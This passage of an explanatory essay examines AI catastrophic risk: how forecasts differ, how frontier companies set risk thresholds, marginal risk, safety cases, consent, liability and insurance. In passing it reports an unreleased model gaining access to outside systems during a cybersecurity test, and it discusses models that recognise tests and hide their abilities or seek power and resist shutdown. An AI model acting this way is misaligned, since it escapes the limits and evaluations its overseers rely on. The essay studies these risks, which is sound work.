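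The forecasts therefore imply far more risk than aviation on any reasonable conversion, but the exact figure of 4,000 depends on the conversion used. The image of daily crashes is also misleading, because AI isn't killing 600,000 people a year. If the forecasters are right, there is a small chance of an enormous loss by 2100, and the most likely number of deaths from such a catastrophe is zero.

### Why estimates of catastrophe differ so much

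Noetel reports that AI researchers and company heads estimate the risk of catastrophe at 2% to 25%. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who want a global ban on superintelligence, consider disaster almost certain if anyone builds it.

People disagree about the risk partly because they are estimating different things. "Catastrophe" can mean extinction or the death of a large part of humanity. The period also matters, since a risk of 1% per year becomes 53% over 75 years. Some people estimate the risk of launching a system today, while others assume that researchers and governments will respond to the danger first. In Bostrom's example, a 50% risk today becomes 19% after nine years of safety work, so two people with the same beliefs about the danger could give either number.

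Small differences between people's estimates can also multiply. Suppose a catastrophe requires five things to happen in turn, such as someone building a superintelligence and then failing to notice that its goals are wrong. If each step is 50% likely once the earlier ones have happened, the catastrophe is about 3% likely. At 90% per step, it is about 59% likely.

The deepest dispute is over what counts as evidence. Yudkowsky, Bostrom and others have argued from theory that almost any goal gives a capable AI reasons to seek power and resist being switched off. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, answers that clean theories about AI behaviour often turn out wrong in practice. Häggström replies that Amodei should explain why the errors would favour humanity. That demand is fair but applies equally to the theorists, since a model seeking power in a test doesn't show how often a more capable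 one would succeed in the world.

Past cases can't settle how likely an AI catastrophe is. Forecasters with good records earned them on questions that were answered within a few years, and nobody can check whether their 2% estimate of catastrophe should have been 10%. Developers have a financial interest in low estimates and campaigners have reputations at stake in high ones, but those interests don't make an estimate wrong.

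### Deciding without an agreed probability

A decision-maker can first work out which probabilities would change the decision. Someone who agrees with the Australians who refused a 1% risk doesn't need to know whether the true figure is 2% or 25%, because both are too high. Someone who relies on Jones's model, with *γ* at 2, 10% growth and no medical benefits, would accept a risk of up to 4.9%. The estimates fall on both sides of that limit, so the disagreement affects the decision and further evidence would be valuable. Averaging the estimates doesn't solve the problem, because the result depends on the type of average. The ordinary average of 2% and 25% is 13.5%, while the geometric average, which forecasters often use for probabilities, is about 7%.

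Deciding whether to wait another year can be easier, because it depends on both how high the risk is and how much it would fall. Suppose only people now alive count, and 0.8% of them die each year. Bostrom's formula then implies that someone who puts the risk at 5% should wait if a year's work would remove about an eighth of it, while someone who puts it at 50% should wait for a reduction of less than a hundredth. If researchers can plausibly remove an eighth of the risk in a year, both people can agree to wait even though they disagree about the probability.

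It also helps to look for ways to get the benefits without the danger. If specialised AI could deliver medicines against ageing, fewer people would die during a pause. In one of Bostrom's scenarios with a 50% starting risk, lowering mortality to that of healthy young adults lengthens the best pause from 1.3 years to 6.3. A government should therefore find out which cures depend on the dangerous system before it accepts a risk of extinction to get them.

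If a launch is still possible, the decision-maker can commit in advance to a rule for responding to test results instead of choosing a date. Bostrom finds that such a rule does better than a fixed delay, provided that the people in charge would wait after a bad result. The tests in that model are weak, since a system with a 20% chance of killing everyone passes each one four times out of five. In real tests, the system may also recognise that it is being tested, so a pass should count for less than a failure.

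Requiring the highest credible estimate to fall within the limit is reasonable for dosing errors but works less well for superintelligence. Some serious researchers put the risk near certainty, so the rule would forbid superintelligence for as long as they held that view. Somebody has to judge which estimates are well reasoned, and it shouldn't be a company that profits from the answer. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* describes a study in which experts judged AI users and the public the most vulnerable groups and placed the main responsibility on developers and governments. According to the study, when many organisations share responsibility, it may end up with none of them. A government can avoid this by naming one body that has the power to stop a launch and must publish its reasons if it doesn't.

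## How AI companies decide what risk to accept

The company that builds a frontier model usually decides itself whether the model's catastrophic risks are acceptable. The EU Code of Practice requires its signatories to explain that decision but lets them choose the limit. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each published a policy on how they decide. The policies follow similar steps, and none gives a number for how much risk may remain.

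### From risk area to release

The companies have no reliable way to calculate how likely a catastrophe is, so they start from what a model can do.

1. **Choose the risk areas.** Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) covers weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and models that speed up AI research or pursue the wrong goals. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) covers chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by AI systems and automated research, but has no threshold for cyberattacks.
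2. **Set capability thresholds.** A capability threshold is a level of ability at which the policy calls for stronger protection. Anthropic has one for models that could significantly help someone with an undergraduate science degree to make a known type of chemical or biological weapon. A higher one applies to models that could replace the few world-leading specialists needed to develop a new type.
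3. **Test the model.** Google DeepMind sets "alert thresholds" that are meant to give warning before a model reaches a critical level. A model that recognises the tests may hide what it can do.
4. **Add protective measures.** These include filters that block dangerous requests, exemptions for vetted users, and security against theft of the model's weights.
5. **Judge what remains.** The company assesses how well the measures work and whether the residual risk is acceptable.
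6. **Release the model or hold it back.** At Anthropic, the chief executive and a "Responsible Scaling Officer" decide. At OpenAI, an internal advisory group makes recommendations, the leadership approves or rejects them, and a board committee oversees the result.

These steps can delay a company's work and raise its expenses. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company may not release a model with "High" capability until it has "sufficiently minimized" the risks, and a model with "Critical" capability needs safeguards even during development. In August 2026, OpenAI paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) while it strengthened its safeguards, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). An unreleased model had gained access to outside systems during a cybersecurity test.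 The company's new monitoring has a computing overhead of about 20%, according to Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026).

On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that Astra was the first model to meet the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. With the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. It therefore needed stronger safeguards before release. By then, OpenAI had already begun rewriting the framework that defines this threshold.

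### What counts as acceptable

A capability threshold determines when a company must add protection, but not how much risk may remain afterwards. The policies are much less definite about that.

| Company | Harm it wants to prevent | Test for the remaining risk | Highest acceptable probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Existential threats, or fundamental destabilisation of global systems | Do the benefits justify it? | Not stated |
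| Google DeepMind | "Severe" harm, and at lower thresholds "significant" harm | Have safeguards brought it to an "acceptable level"? | Not stated |
| OpenAI | Death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | Have safeguards "sufficiently minimized" it? | Not stated |

OpenAI comes closest to stating a limit, because it defines the size of the harm. But its definition covers both a one-in-ten yearly chance of 5,000 deaths, or 500 expected deaths a year, and a one-in-a-million yearly chance, or one expected death every 200 years. A reader of the policy can't tell which of these risks the company would accept.

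Google DeepMind's policy defines acceptable risk circularly. A model that can help with weapons or cyberattacks poses an acceptable risk if safeguards have reduced the risk to an acceptable level. The policy lists factors to consider, such as how widely the company will release the model and how often similar harm has happened. The company also calls for protection in proportion to the risk, "thus balancing safety with innovation", and acknowledges that the assessment will often be partly subjective. For misuse, it has to make this judgement only before releasing a model to outsiders. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside analysis, concludes that the policy still relies on internal judgement with limited external accountability.

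Anthropic promises less in its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) than it used to. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the first version set out the measures needed to keep catastrophic risk acceptable and committed the company to pause if it couldn't put them in place in time. Anthropic (2026) replaced that approach in February. The policy now separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and it doesn't commit the company to meeting the industry standard alone.

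In exchange, Anthropic now has to publish a risk report every three to six months explaining whether the benefits of its models justify their risks. This makes its reasoning easier to inspect. But Anthropic adds up benefits to the world as a whole, much as the cost-benefit analyst did in the heating example, and the test doesn't require those benefits to reach the people exposed to the risks. Anthropic also earns money from the models whose benefits it is weighing.

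### Marginal risk and its baselines

Companies often judge a model by its marginal risk, the risk it adds compared with some baseline. The choice of baseline can determine the result. A model that explains how to grow a dangerous microbe may add a lot of risk compared with a library, less compared with a search engine, and almost none compared with a rival's model that gives the same explanation.

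Some capability thresholds use a fixed baseline. According to *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI compares the help a model gives with biological weapons to the help available from 2021 tools. For new types of weapon, Anthropic's example of a baseline is a world with only the best AI models of 2023.

However, companies can judge the remaining risk relative to the risk that other companies' models already pose. Google DeepMind may consider what other public models can do, because its own release probably adds little risk if they are equally capable and have few safeguards. Anthropic may make a similar argument, but it must acknowledge when the absolute risk is significant, compare its models and safeguards with its competitors', and describe what it has done to encourage regulation. If the argument plays a major role in a decision, the board and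 a separate oversight body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, must approve the report.

Withholding a model does little to reduce risk when an equally capable one is already public. But if every company reasons this way about every release, the total risk can grow even though each release adds little.

Suppose the chance of a mass-casualty attack is 1% a year before any of these models exist, and each new model raises that chance by a twentieth of what it was the day before. Every company follows the rule that a release may not raise the existing risk by more than a tenth. (The numbers are invented.)

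| Releases so far | Yearly chance of an attack | Increase from the latest release | Increase since the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.05% | 5% | 5% |
| 12 | 1.80% | 5% | 80% |
| 24 | 3.23% | 5% | 223% |
| 36 | 5.79% | 5% | 479% |

If three companies each release four models a year, they reach the last row in three years. By then the risk is nearly six times its original level, even though every release comfortably passed. A fixed ceiling of twice the original risk would have stopped the fifteenth release.

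A moving baseline can also leave nobody responsible. Suppose two companies offer equally dangerous models, and either model alone would raise the yearly chance of an attack from 1% to 3%. With both available, the chance is still 3%, because an attacker needs only one. Together the models triple the risk, but each company can truthfully report that its own model has no marginal risk, because withdrawing it alone would change nothing.

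A company can reasonably use marginal risk to work out what difference its own decision makes. But it can't use marginal risk to judge whether the total risk is acceptable, and if it looks only at its own share, it has no reason to check.

### How the policies scored

In December 2025, the organisation SaferAI published *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), an assessment of twelve companies' policies. It uses 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as nuclear power and aviation. The researchers scored every policy on each criterion, from 0% if it didn't mention the subject to 100% if it met the highest possible standard. One researcher gave the first score and two others reviewed it.

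The overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. OpenAI scored 33% and Google DeepMind 20%. Low scores were expected because the benchmark is deliberately demanding and the industry is young. But a company that copied the best existing provision on every criterion would have scored 54%, so most companies could have done much better without inventing anything.

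Scores for setting a risk tolerance, the maximum risk a company will accept, were among the lowest. Meta did best with 22%, followed by OpenAI with 16% and xAI with 13%, and almost all the others were below 10%. xAI named a harm of more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage from weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorism, but set no tolerance for losing control of a model. No company combined the severity of a harm with its probability.

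None of the companies documented a process for setting its risk tolerance either. Almost all of them scored 0% for seeking outside guidance or public input. Google DeepMind scored 10% for referring to research and to information shared in industry forums, which falls well short of asking the public. The Queensland survey found that Australians do have views on how much risk is acceptable.

The scores measure what companies have written down, and their practice may be better or worse. A company might consult widely and not mention it. Another might break its promises, as xAI did when it released Grok 4 without the report its policy had led people to expect. Stelling and colleagues disclose that SaferAI helped write G42's policy, which came third with 24%. Anthropic's score is for its May 2025 policy, before the rewrite. The current version has more detailed rules on reporting but still no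 numerical tolerance.

### Common thresholds from expected harm

Because each company writes its own thresholds, the same ability can count as dangerous at one company and require no safeguards at another. In April 2026, OpenAI rated its GPT-5.5 model High for cybersecurity and added safeguards. The same month, Anthropic's Mythos Preview completed a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network in six of ten attempts, compared with two of ten for GPT-5.5. Anthropic's policy had no cybersecurity threshold, so the company could take precautions, but the policy didn't require them.

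Anterola and colleagues try to put such thresholds on a common scale. For each type of attack, they calculate:

expected harm per year = number of attempts × chance of success × harm per success

Suppose criminals send a million fraudulent messages a year, 1% of them succeed, and each success costs the victim $5,000. The expected harm is $50 million. If AI lets them send 1.2 million messages and raises the success rate to 1.2%, the harm becomes $72 million, so AI has added $22 million. Repeating this for every type of attack and adding up the results gives the total harm from AI.

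The cybercrime calculation starts from an estimated $500 billion in worldwide damage a year without AI, though the figure could be as low as $100 billion or as high as $1 trillion. Giving the public access to a model as capable as Mythos Preview would add about $67.9 billion a year. Anterola and colleagues compare this with the $1 billion that California and New York use to define a catastrophic risk. To stay below that figure, safeguards would have to cut the added damage to about 1.5% of what it would be with public access. A threshold based only on a model's capabilities doesn't account for the possibility that the same model might be acceptable for a company's own staff to use but unacceptable for everyone else.

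These figures are rough because most of the inputs are the researchers' own assumptions and the risk model leaves out the help that AI gives to defenders. If defenders cancelled all the added harm from phishing and common malware, $18.25 billion would remain. The comparison with $1 billion is also inexact, because the laws refer to a single incident while the total consists mostly of small crimes. Anterola and colleagues acknowledge all this, and their proposed minimum threshold doesn't depend on the dollar figures. It would require stronger safeguards as soon as an AI model can complete the whole simulated attack within a fixed computing budget, which no model did before 2026.

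They couldn't propose a usable number for biological weapons. Sophisticated attacks are so rare that nobody can check an estimate against experience, and no existing test repeatable by other companies covers every stage from planning to release. An attacker has to get through all the stages, so if AI raises the chance of success in planning from 50% to 100%, the overall chance only doubles, and it may still be tiny if making the weapon remains hard. A high score on a planning test is therefore weak evidence of danger by itself, though Anterola and colleagues warn that automated laboratories are making the practical stages easier too.

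For automated AI research, the proposed threshold is a model that makes AI progress at least five times faster than the trend for three months. The companies' own thresholds look different but nearly agree with this one. Anthropic's refers to doubling the rate of progress, so a year would bring 24 months' worth, 12 more than usual. Three months at five times the normal speed would bring 15 months' worth, also 12 more than usual. The drawback is that by the time anyone has measured three such months, the industry has already made more than a year of normal progress.

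### Safety cases and outside checks

Other dangerous industries often require a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. For frontier AI, Stelling and colleagues distinguish three kinds of argument a developer can make: that the model is unable to cause a given harm, that safeguards would prevent it, or that the model is unlikely to try.

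In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring structured safety documents before any frontier training with reinforcement learning continues. Ideally these would be full safety cases, but OpenAI calls that an "aspirational north star" because each new level of ability brings behaviour that is hard to foresee. A safety case also has to show that a model is safe enough, and OpenAI hasn't published a figure for "enough". Aircraft makers, by comparison, have a fixed target, such as one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours.

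Anthropic's policy says the argument that AI systems won't commit sabotage may at first rest heavily on what the systems are unable to do. Such an argument weakens every time a developer makes its models more capable, which is a central part of its business. An argument based on good training may last longer, because the same training may also make a model's successor safe.

That difference matters more than the agreement because it affects whether later models will be safe. If a model is safe because it was trained well, its successor may be too, but safety that depends on limited capability weakens each time Anthropic improves its models. METR also doubted that its own methods would have detected a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public report, METR thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

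In November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that four outside organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, would assess its models and safeguards from inside the company. They can publish their findings, though OpenAI may remove confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

Outside reviewers also need to examine whether the company's decisions were sound. Anthropic commissions a separate review of its compliance with the policy about once a year, but it covers "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". Such a review can confirm that the right people signed a decision to release a model, but the public can't learn from it whether they accepted too much risk.

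### Whether companies should decide

The companies have a reasonable case for making these decisions themselves. They know their models best, and some of what they know would help attackers if they published it. They can also act faster than a legislature, which might take years to change a threshold. Anthropic amended its policy four times in the five months after the February rewrite.

A company's knowledge and speed are good reasons for it to estimate the risk and run the safeguards, but weaker reasons for it to choose the limit on acceptable risk. A nuclear operator also knows its reactor better than anyone else, and it still has to meet a limit set by a regulator.

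The argument from competition is harder to answer. Anthropic argues in its policy that if one developer paused while others went ahead, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. Google DeepMind warns that some safeguards do much less good unless the whole industry adopts them. If they are right, a company could accept a risk that it would refuse if its rivals were more careful, and still leave everybody slightly safer.

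Khlaaf and West think such reasoning lowers safety standards on the pretext of security. They argue that companies and their allies invoke a race with China to justify adopting military AI quickly. Chauncey Starr had helped develop the atomic bomb and worked during a real arms race, yet he still wanted society to decide how much risk to accept. Khlaaf and West also argue that the policy could undermine its own purpose, because an army that lowers its standards to get AI sooner may end up with systems that fail in battle or that an enemy can hack.

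This is persuasive for weapons and infrastructure, where the country that cuts corners suffers from the faults. It doesn't settle whether one developer's pause would make the world safer, because that depends on what the others would do. But the charge applies to any policy that lets a company relax its safeguards because its rivals have weak ones. If every company has such a clause, each can use the others' weak safeguards to justify relaxing its own, and Stelling and colleagues warn that standards could weaken across the industry as a result.

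Anthropic's policy partly addresses this objection. If the company has clear evidence that it is well ahead with a highly capable model, it promises to delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If all its competitors at that level have strong safety measures, it promises to match them, and to delay if necessary. But Anthropic itself decides whether either condition holds, and it expects that it often won't have enough information to tell.

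Competition is also a better argument for binding rules than for leaving the decision to companies, because a limit on every developer would remove the disadvantage of being careful. The companies partly accept this. Anthropic writes that the best way to carry out its recommendations would probably be for third parties to govern all the relevant developers, and OpenAI wants Congress to pass mandatory national safety requirements. National rules wouldn't bind developers abroad, so some of the competitive pressure would remain. Until binding rules exist, a company that accepts a higher risk because of its rivals could publish the limit it would have set without them, so that the people exposed can see how much of the risk it blames on competition.

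## Consent, compensation and liability for those exposed

A company that accepts a risk on other people's behalf can make the arrangement fairer by asking them first, informing them, moving the risk elsewhere, sharing its gains with them, or paying them if they come to harm. Consent has the strongest moral effect, because someone who freely agrees to a risk has much less to complain about afterwards. It is also the hardest to get for a system that affects millions of people.

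### Actual, tacit and hypothetical consent

People give actual consent when they understand a risk, could refuse it, and say yes. The volunteer who tries an early version of the hospital's model on their own prescriptions gives this consent, but only for the version the hospital explained. If the supplier changes the model, the hospital should ask again.

Tacit consent is agreement inferred from conduct, such as living in a city or continuing to use a website. The philosopher David Hume attacked this idea in 1748 with the example of a man who was carried aboard a ship in his sleep and could leave only by jumping into the sea. Staying on board hardly shows that the man accepts the captain's authority, because conduct is good evidence of consent only when refusing is easy. A pedestrian in a city with driverless taxis is in a similar position, whereas a passenger who books one could easily have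 done something else.

Hypothetical consent is what people would agree to if asked. Doctors rely on it when they treat an unconscious patient. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin objected that a hypothetical contract is "no contract at all", and this seems right. Saying that users would agree to the heating software in their boilers amounts to arguing that it is good for them. The argument may be sound, but the users still haven't given the company permission, and guesses about what people would accept can be wrong. Half the Australians in the Queensland survey, for example, refused a gamble that is worth taking under Bostrom's simplest model.

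### Why everyone can't have a veto

If every exposed person had to agree, a single refusal would stop a project. A taxi service that needed every pedestrian in a city to agree would never start. If each of the thousand villagers beside the heating plant had a 1% chance of refusing, independently of the others, they would all agree with probability 0.99^1000, or about one in 23,000.

Some people would also refuse in order to get a larger payment. The plant saves its users £50 million, so a villager who could block it might demand most of that. If each villager demanded £100,000, the total would be £100 million and the plan would fail, even if everyone would have accepted less.

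Giving everyone a veto doesn't free people from imposed risks. A resident who blocked driverless taxis would leave the neighbours exposed to human drivers without their consent. In practice, the veto gives power to whoever prefers things as they are.

Letting individuals refuse works well when their refusal affects only them. A patient can ask for a doctor's instructions instead of the model's without taking the model away from anyone else, so the hospital should offer that choice. When people can only accept or refuse a risk together, somebody has to decide for the group.

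### Substitutes for individual consent

When the people exposed to a risk can't each be asked for consent, elected representatives usually decide for them. Representatives can weigh one group's risk against another's gain, and voters can remove them. But voters choose between whole political programmes rather than individual risks, and a million users who benefit can easily outvote a thousand villagers who bear the risk. People abroad and future generations have no vote.

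A citizens' panel can look at one question in more depth. The organisers choose members of the public, often at random, give them evidence and time to discuss it, and ask for recommendations. AI companies have tried looser versions. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on rules for a chatbot. About half of the resulting ideas matched the company's own rules. Anthropic trained an experimental model on the public's version, and in March 2024 it announced that its Claude 3 models used one principle from the exercise, on respect for disability rights. The public therefore had some influence, but Anthropic chose the question, which did not cover how much risk the company could impose, and decided which ideas to adopt.

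Reviews by affected communities focus on the people with the most at stake. In August 2023, California's Public Utilities Commission heard about six hours of public comment on whether to let Waymo and its rival Cruise charge for rides throughout San Francisco at any hour. The city's fire department had recorded more than 50 cases that year of driverless cars interfering with its crews. The commission approved the expansion three to one.

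That October, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which ran her over and then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over. The state suspended Cruise's driverless permits. The fire department had warned about a different problem, and Waymo's later injury record suggests that the commission wasn't wrong about Waymo. Still, the crews could voice their concerns but had no power to delay the expansion or attach a condition to it.

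In 1969, Sherry Arnstein, who had advised the American government on public participation, classed consultation without any power over the result as tokenism, because officials can listen and then do what they had already planned. A review panel without a veto could still have real influence if it could delay a launch for a few months and require a regulator to answer its objections in writing.

### Informing people and moving the risk

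Information helps people who can act on it. Patients who know that a model drafted their instructions will know what to investigate if something goes wrong. A road worker gains much less from a leaflet about driverless taxis, because they still have to work on the road. A company can also use warnings to shift blame, by treating everyone it has warned as having accepted the danger.

The people who get the best information about a risk are sometimes not those who most need it. Anthropic had to describe its risks to investors before selling shares to the public. The company warned in its filing that a catastrophic AI incident could harm the public and cause losses beyond insurers' capacity, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026). Investors can avoid the financial risk of owning the shares by not buying them, but the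 public can't opt out of exposure to such an incident.

Moving a risk can help people who can't avoid it themselves. For example, putting the heating software in users' boilers moves the danger from the villagers to the people who save money. But Ziosi and colleagues don't include risk transfer in their definition of mitigation, because transferring a risk doesn't itself reduce harm.

Spreading a risk more evenly can weaken the case for reducing it. In the earlier port example, AI trucks gave each of 250 residents of one lane a one-in-12,500 chance of death per year, so the port had to buy better sensors. If it rotated the trucks through 40 similar lanes, 10,000 residents would each face a one-in-500,000 risk. That is fairer, but expected deaths would be the same, and under the British rules of thumb the port could refuse to buy the sensors. A regulator should therefore require the affordable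 precautions first and let the company spread only the risk that remains.

### Sharing the gain beforehand

A company can also pay exposed people in advance, whether or not anyone is later hurt. Unlike the potential compensation in cost-benefit analysis, this money reaches them. If the heating users gave up half their savings, each villager would receive £25,000 and each user would still be £25 better off. Some villagers would probably accept the plant on those terms.

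The payment doesn't make the plant any safer, and one villager is still expected to die. It also tempts the company to look for a village where people will accept the danger for little money because they need it. A limit on individual risk should therefore apply however much the company offers.

Sharing gains works better when money can replace what people lose, such as taxi drivers' fares. A levy of 10 cents on each mile that Waymo's taxis drive would raise about $21 million a year, or $5,200 for each of the roughly 4,000 full-time drivers whose work the taxis do. Replacing an annual income of $40,000 for each driver would take a levy of about 77 cents a mile, which passengers might notice in their fares. A city could instead pay for a year or two of retraining, although older drivers might gain little from it.

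### How paying for harm changes a developer's care

Compensation helps the victim and can also prevent harm, because a developer that expects to pay it has a reason to be careful. Suppose the supplier of the hospital's model can buy up to three rounds of testing at £1 million each. The figures are invented and in millions of pounds.

| Rounds of testing | Expected harm to patients | Supplier's cost if it pays for all harm | Supplier's cost if it pays for none | Supplier's cost if it pays for a fifth |
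|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | **0** | **2** |
| 1 | 6 | 7 | 1 | 2.2 |
| 2 | 4 | **6** | 2 | 2.8 |
| 3 | 3.2 | 6.2 | 3 | 3.64 |

The bold figures show the cheapest choice in each case. A supplier that pays for all harm buys two rounds of testing, because a third would cost £1 million and prevent only £0.8 million of harm. A supplier that pays for nothing buys no tests, which leaves patients with £6 million more expected harm.

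The last column is the most worrying because it shows that partial liability can produce no more care than no liability. A supplier that pays for a fifth of the harm buys no tests, since the first round costs £1 million and saves it only £0.8 million in claims.

Full liability can discourage useful products. In the earlier example, an AI system's dosing errors would kill three patients where doctors' errors killed four. A supplier that had to pay for the three deaths, with no credit for preventing the other four, might withdraw. This problem largely disappears if the hospital also pays for its doctors' mistakes. At the British value of about £2.3 million per death, switching to the AI system would save the hospital £9.1 million. It could cover the supplier's £6.8 million through a higher price and still save money.

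### Where payment fails

A death often costs a company much less than the value regulators place on preventing it. In 2020, England and Wales set the fixed payment for bereavement at £15,120, while the value HSE places on preventing a death is about 150 times as much. Only a few close relatives can claim the bereavement payment, and the person who died, who lost the most, receives nothing. A family can also claim for lost financial support, but a retired widower may have supported nobody, so his death from an overdose could cost the supplier less than an injury that requires lifelong care.

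Other victims can't trace the harm. A pensioner who loses money to a fraudulent letter may never learn that a chatbot wrote it, let alone which one. In 1980, California's Supreme Court partly solved this problem for women who had been harmed by a drug their mothers took but couldn't identify its manufacturer. It let them claim from the main manufacturers in proportion to market share. That approach suits AI poorly, because models differ in their safeguards, and a careful developer would pay as much as a careless one with the same market share.

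Some losses are more than the company responsible could pay. Suppose a developer worth £1 billion has a one-in-1,000 chance each year of causing £100 billion of damage. A safeguard costing £10 million a year would halve that chance and prevent an expected £50 million of damage a year. But the company can't lose more than it has, so the safeguard would save it only £0.5 million a year in expected payments. A purely selfish company would refuse to buy it. If the damage were human extinction, nobody would be left to pay or receive compensation.

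### The nuclear insurance pool

In the 1950s, private insurers in the United States wouldn't fully cover a reactor accident, so Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957. As since amended, the act requires each operator to buy about $500 million of private insurance per site. If an accident costs more, every operator in the country contributes up to about $166 million for each of its reactors. The pool comes to roughly $16 billion. Operators owe nothing beyond that, but Congress has committed to consider what else victims need.

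Two features of nuclear liability law would be useful for AI. After a serious release of radiation, operators give up most of their legal defences, so victims don't have to prove that anyone was careless. Each operator also pays for the others' accidents, which gives it a reason to care how they run their plants.

The cap is the main weakness. In 2016, Japan's government estimated the total cost of the Fukushima accident, including the clean-up, at 21.5 trillion yen (nearly $190 billion at the time), more than ten times the American pool. Taxpayers and victims bear any loss above the cap, so the cap in effect subsidizes the industry.

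An AI pool would also have fewer members and less certain claims. Investigators can trace radiation to a reactor, but they may never learn which model helped an attacker. If five developers each owed $10 billion after a disaster, the pool would nominally total $50 billion, but all five might struggle to pay if the disaster made customers abandon AI.

### European liability law

Producers in Europe have been liable for defective products since 1985, and the EU updated the rules in 2024, according to the European Commission's *Liability for defective products*. The new directive treats software, including AI, as a product. Member states must adopt it by December 9, 2026, and it applies to products that reach the market after that date. Victims must show that a defect harmed them, but not that the company was careless. A court may presume that the defect existed or that it caused the harm if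 the technology makes this excessively difficult to prove.

The directive covers death, injury, and damage to property or private data. According to ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026), a company that sells an AI agent under its own brand must pay for injuries to people but not for lost money. ActuIA's example is JPMorgan, which leaves its customers to bear the losses an agent causes.

| Who suffers the harm | Can they claim under the new directive? |
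|---|---|
| A patient who follows a wrong dose from defective software | Yes |
| A villager whom defective heating software injures | Yes, without having bought anything |
| A customer whose AI agent makes a disastrous investment | No, because the loss is only financial |
| A job applicant whom hiring software rejects unfairly | No, though discrimination law may help |
| A company that an unreleased model hacks during testing | No, because the directive protects only individuals |

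A producer can usually avoid liability by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. AI developers may try this defence often, since they don't fully understand their own models.

A second directive would have helped with fault-based claims by letting courts presume, in some cases, that a company's breach of duty had caused an AI system's output. The Commission proposed it in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, reports that socialist and green members of the European Parliament called for new liability rules in October 2026. Arba Kokalari, a centre-right member, answered that the AI Act already gives Europe a full rulebook. But that Act mainly regulates what companies do before harm occurs and doesn't entitle injured people to compensation.

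Jahangir (2026) notes in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* that the liability debate now includes harm during testing. One Green member wants liability to cover testing and development. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has suggested a liability framework for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own.

### Why insurers are wary

Insurance can ensure that a small company is able to pay its victims. Insurers can also reward companies that take precautions by charging them less. A policy that excludes AI provides neither benefit.

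American insurers can add three standard AI exclusions to business liability policies (Jergler, 2026, *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*). The broadest excludes injury, property damage and harms such as defamation that arise from generative AI. In July 2026 nobody yet knew how many insurers would use them. Most policies don't mention AI, so claims may end in dispute (Rosanes, 2026, *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered*). John Doyle, head of the insurance broker Marsh, warned that broad exclusions could also cause "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*).

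Insurers have good reason to be cautious because AI failures can happen together. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 hospitals, each with a one-in-1,000 chance per year of a £10 million claim. If the hospitals fail independently, the insurer can expect about one claim a year. If they all use one model and fail together, it pays nothing in most years but £10 billion in a year when the model fails. The average cost is £10 million a year either way, but the insurer needs vastly larger reserves in the second case. Joe Lam, who helped write the standard clauses, argues that without exclusions some insurers would refuse to cover a business at all.

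Large developers also have gaps in their insurance. Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*, reports that Anthropic's insurance didn't fully pay for a $1.5 billion copyright settlement. A government could require insurance up to the amount the market will provide and add an industry pool above it, as the nuclear scheme does. The only real protection against losses too large for any pool is to prevent them.

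### The California suit

On November 12, 2026, Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. The groups want a court order that would prevent each company from developing or deploying any system more capable than its best at the time of filing, according to EconoTimes' *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (2026). The order would also bar the companies from letting AI systems direct research into more capable ones.

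The nonprofits rely on California's law against unfair business practices and argue that the companies are creating a public nuisance by endangering health and property. Much of their evidence comes from the companies. The complaint quotes executives' warnings about human extinction and cites Anthropic's statement to investors that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophe.

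The plaintiffs must first show that they are entitled to sue. The California statute requires a private plaintiff to have lost money or property, and the catastrophe hasn't happened yet. The plaintiffs say they had to divert resources from other work, according to *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (Swenson, 2026). California's Supreme Court accepted a similar argument from a doctors' association in 2023, so the claim isn't hopeless, but lawyers in Law360's *Sue To Stop AI Armageddon?* are sceptical about suing to stop an AI disaster before it happens.

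If the suit succeeded, four organisations would in effect have used a veto on everyone's behalf. Patients who might benefit from better models aren't parties to the case. Developers outside the suit could also carry on. But the companies now decide to go ahead on everyone's behalf, also without asking them.

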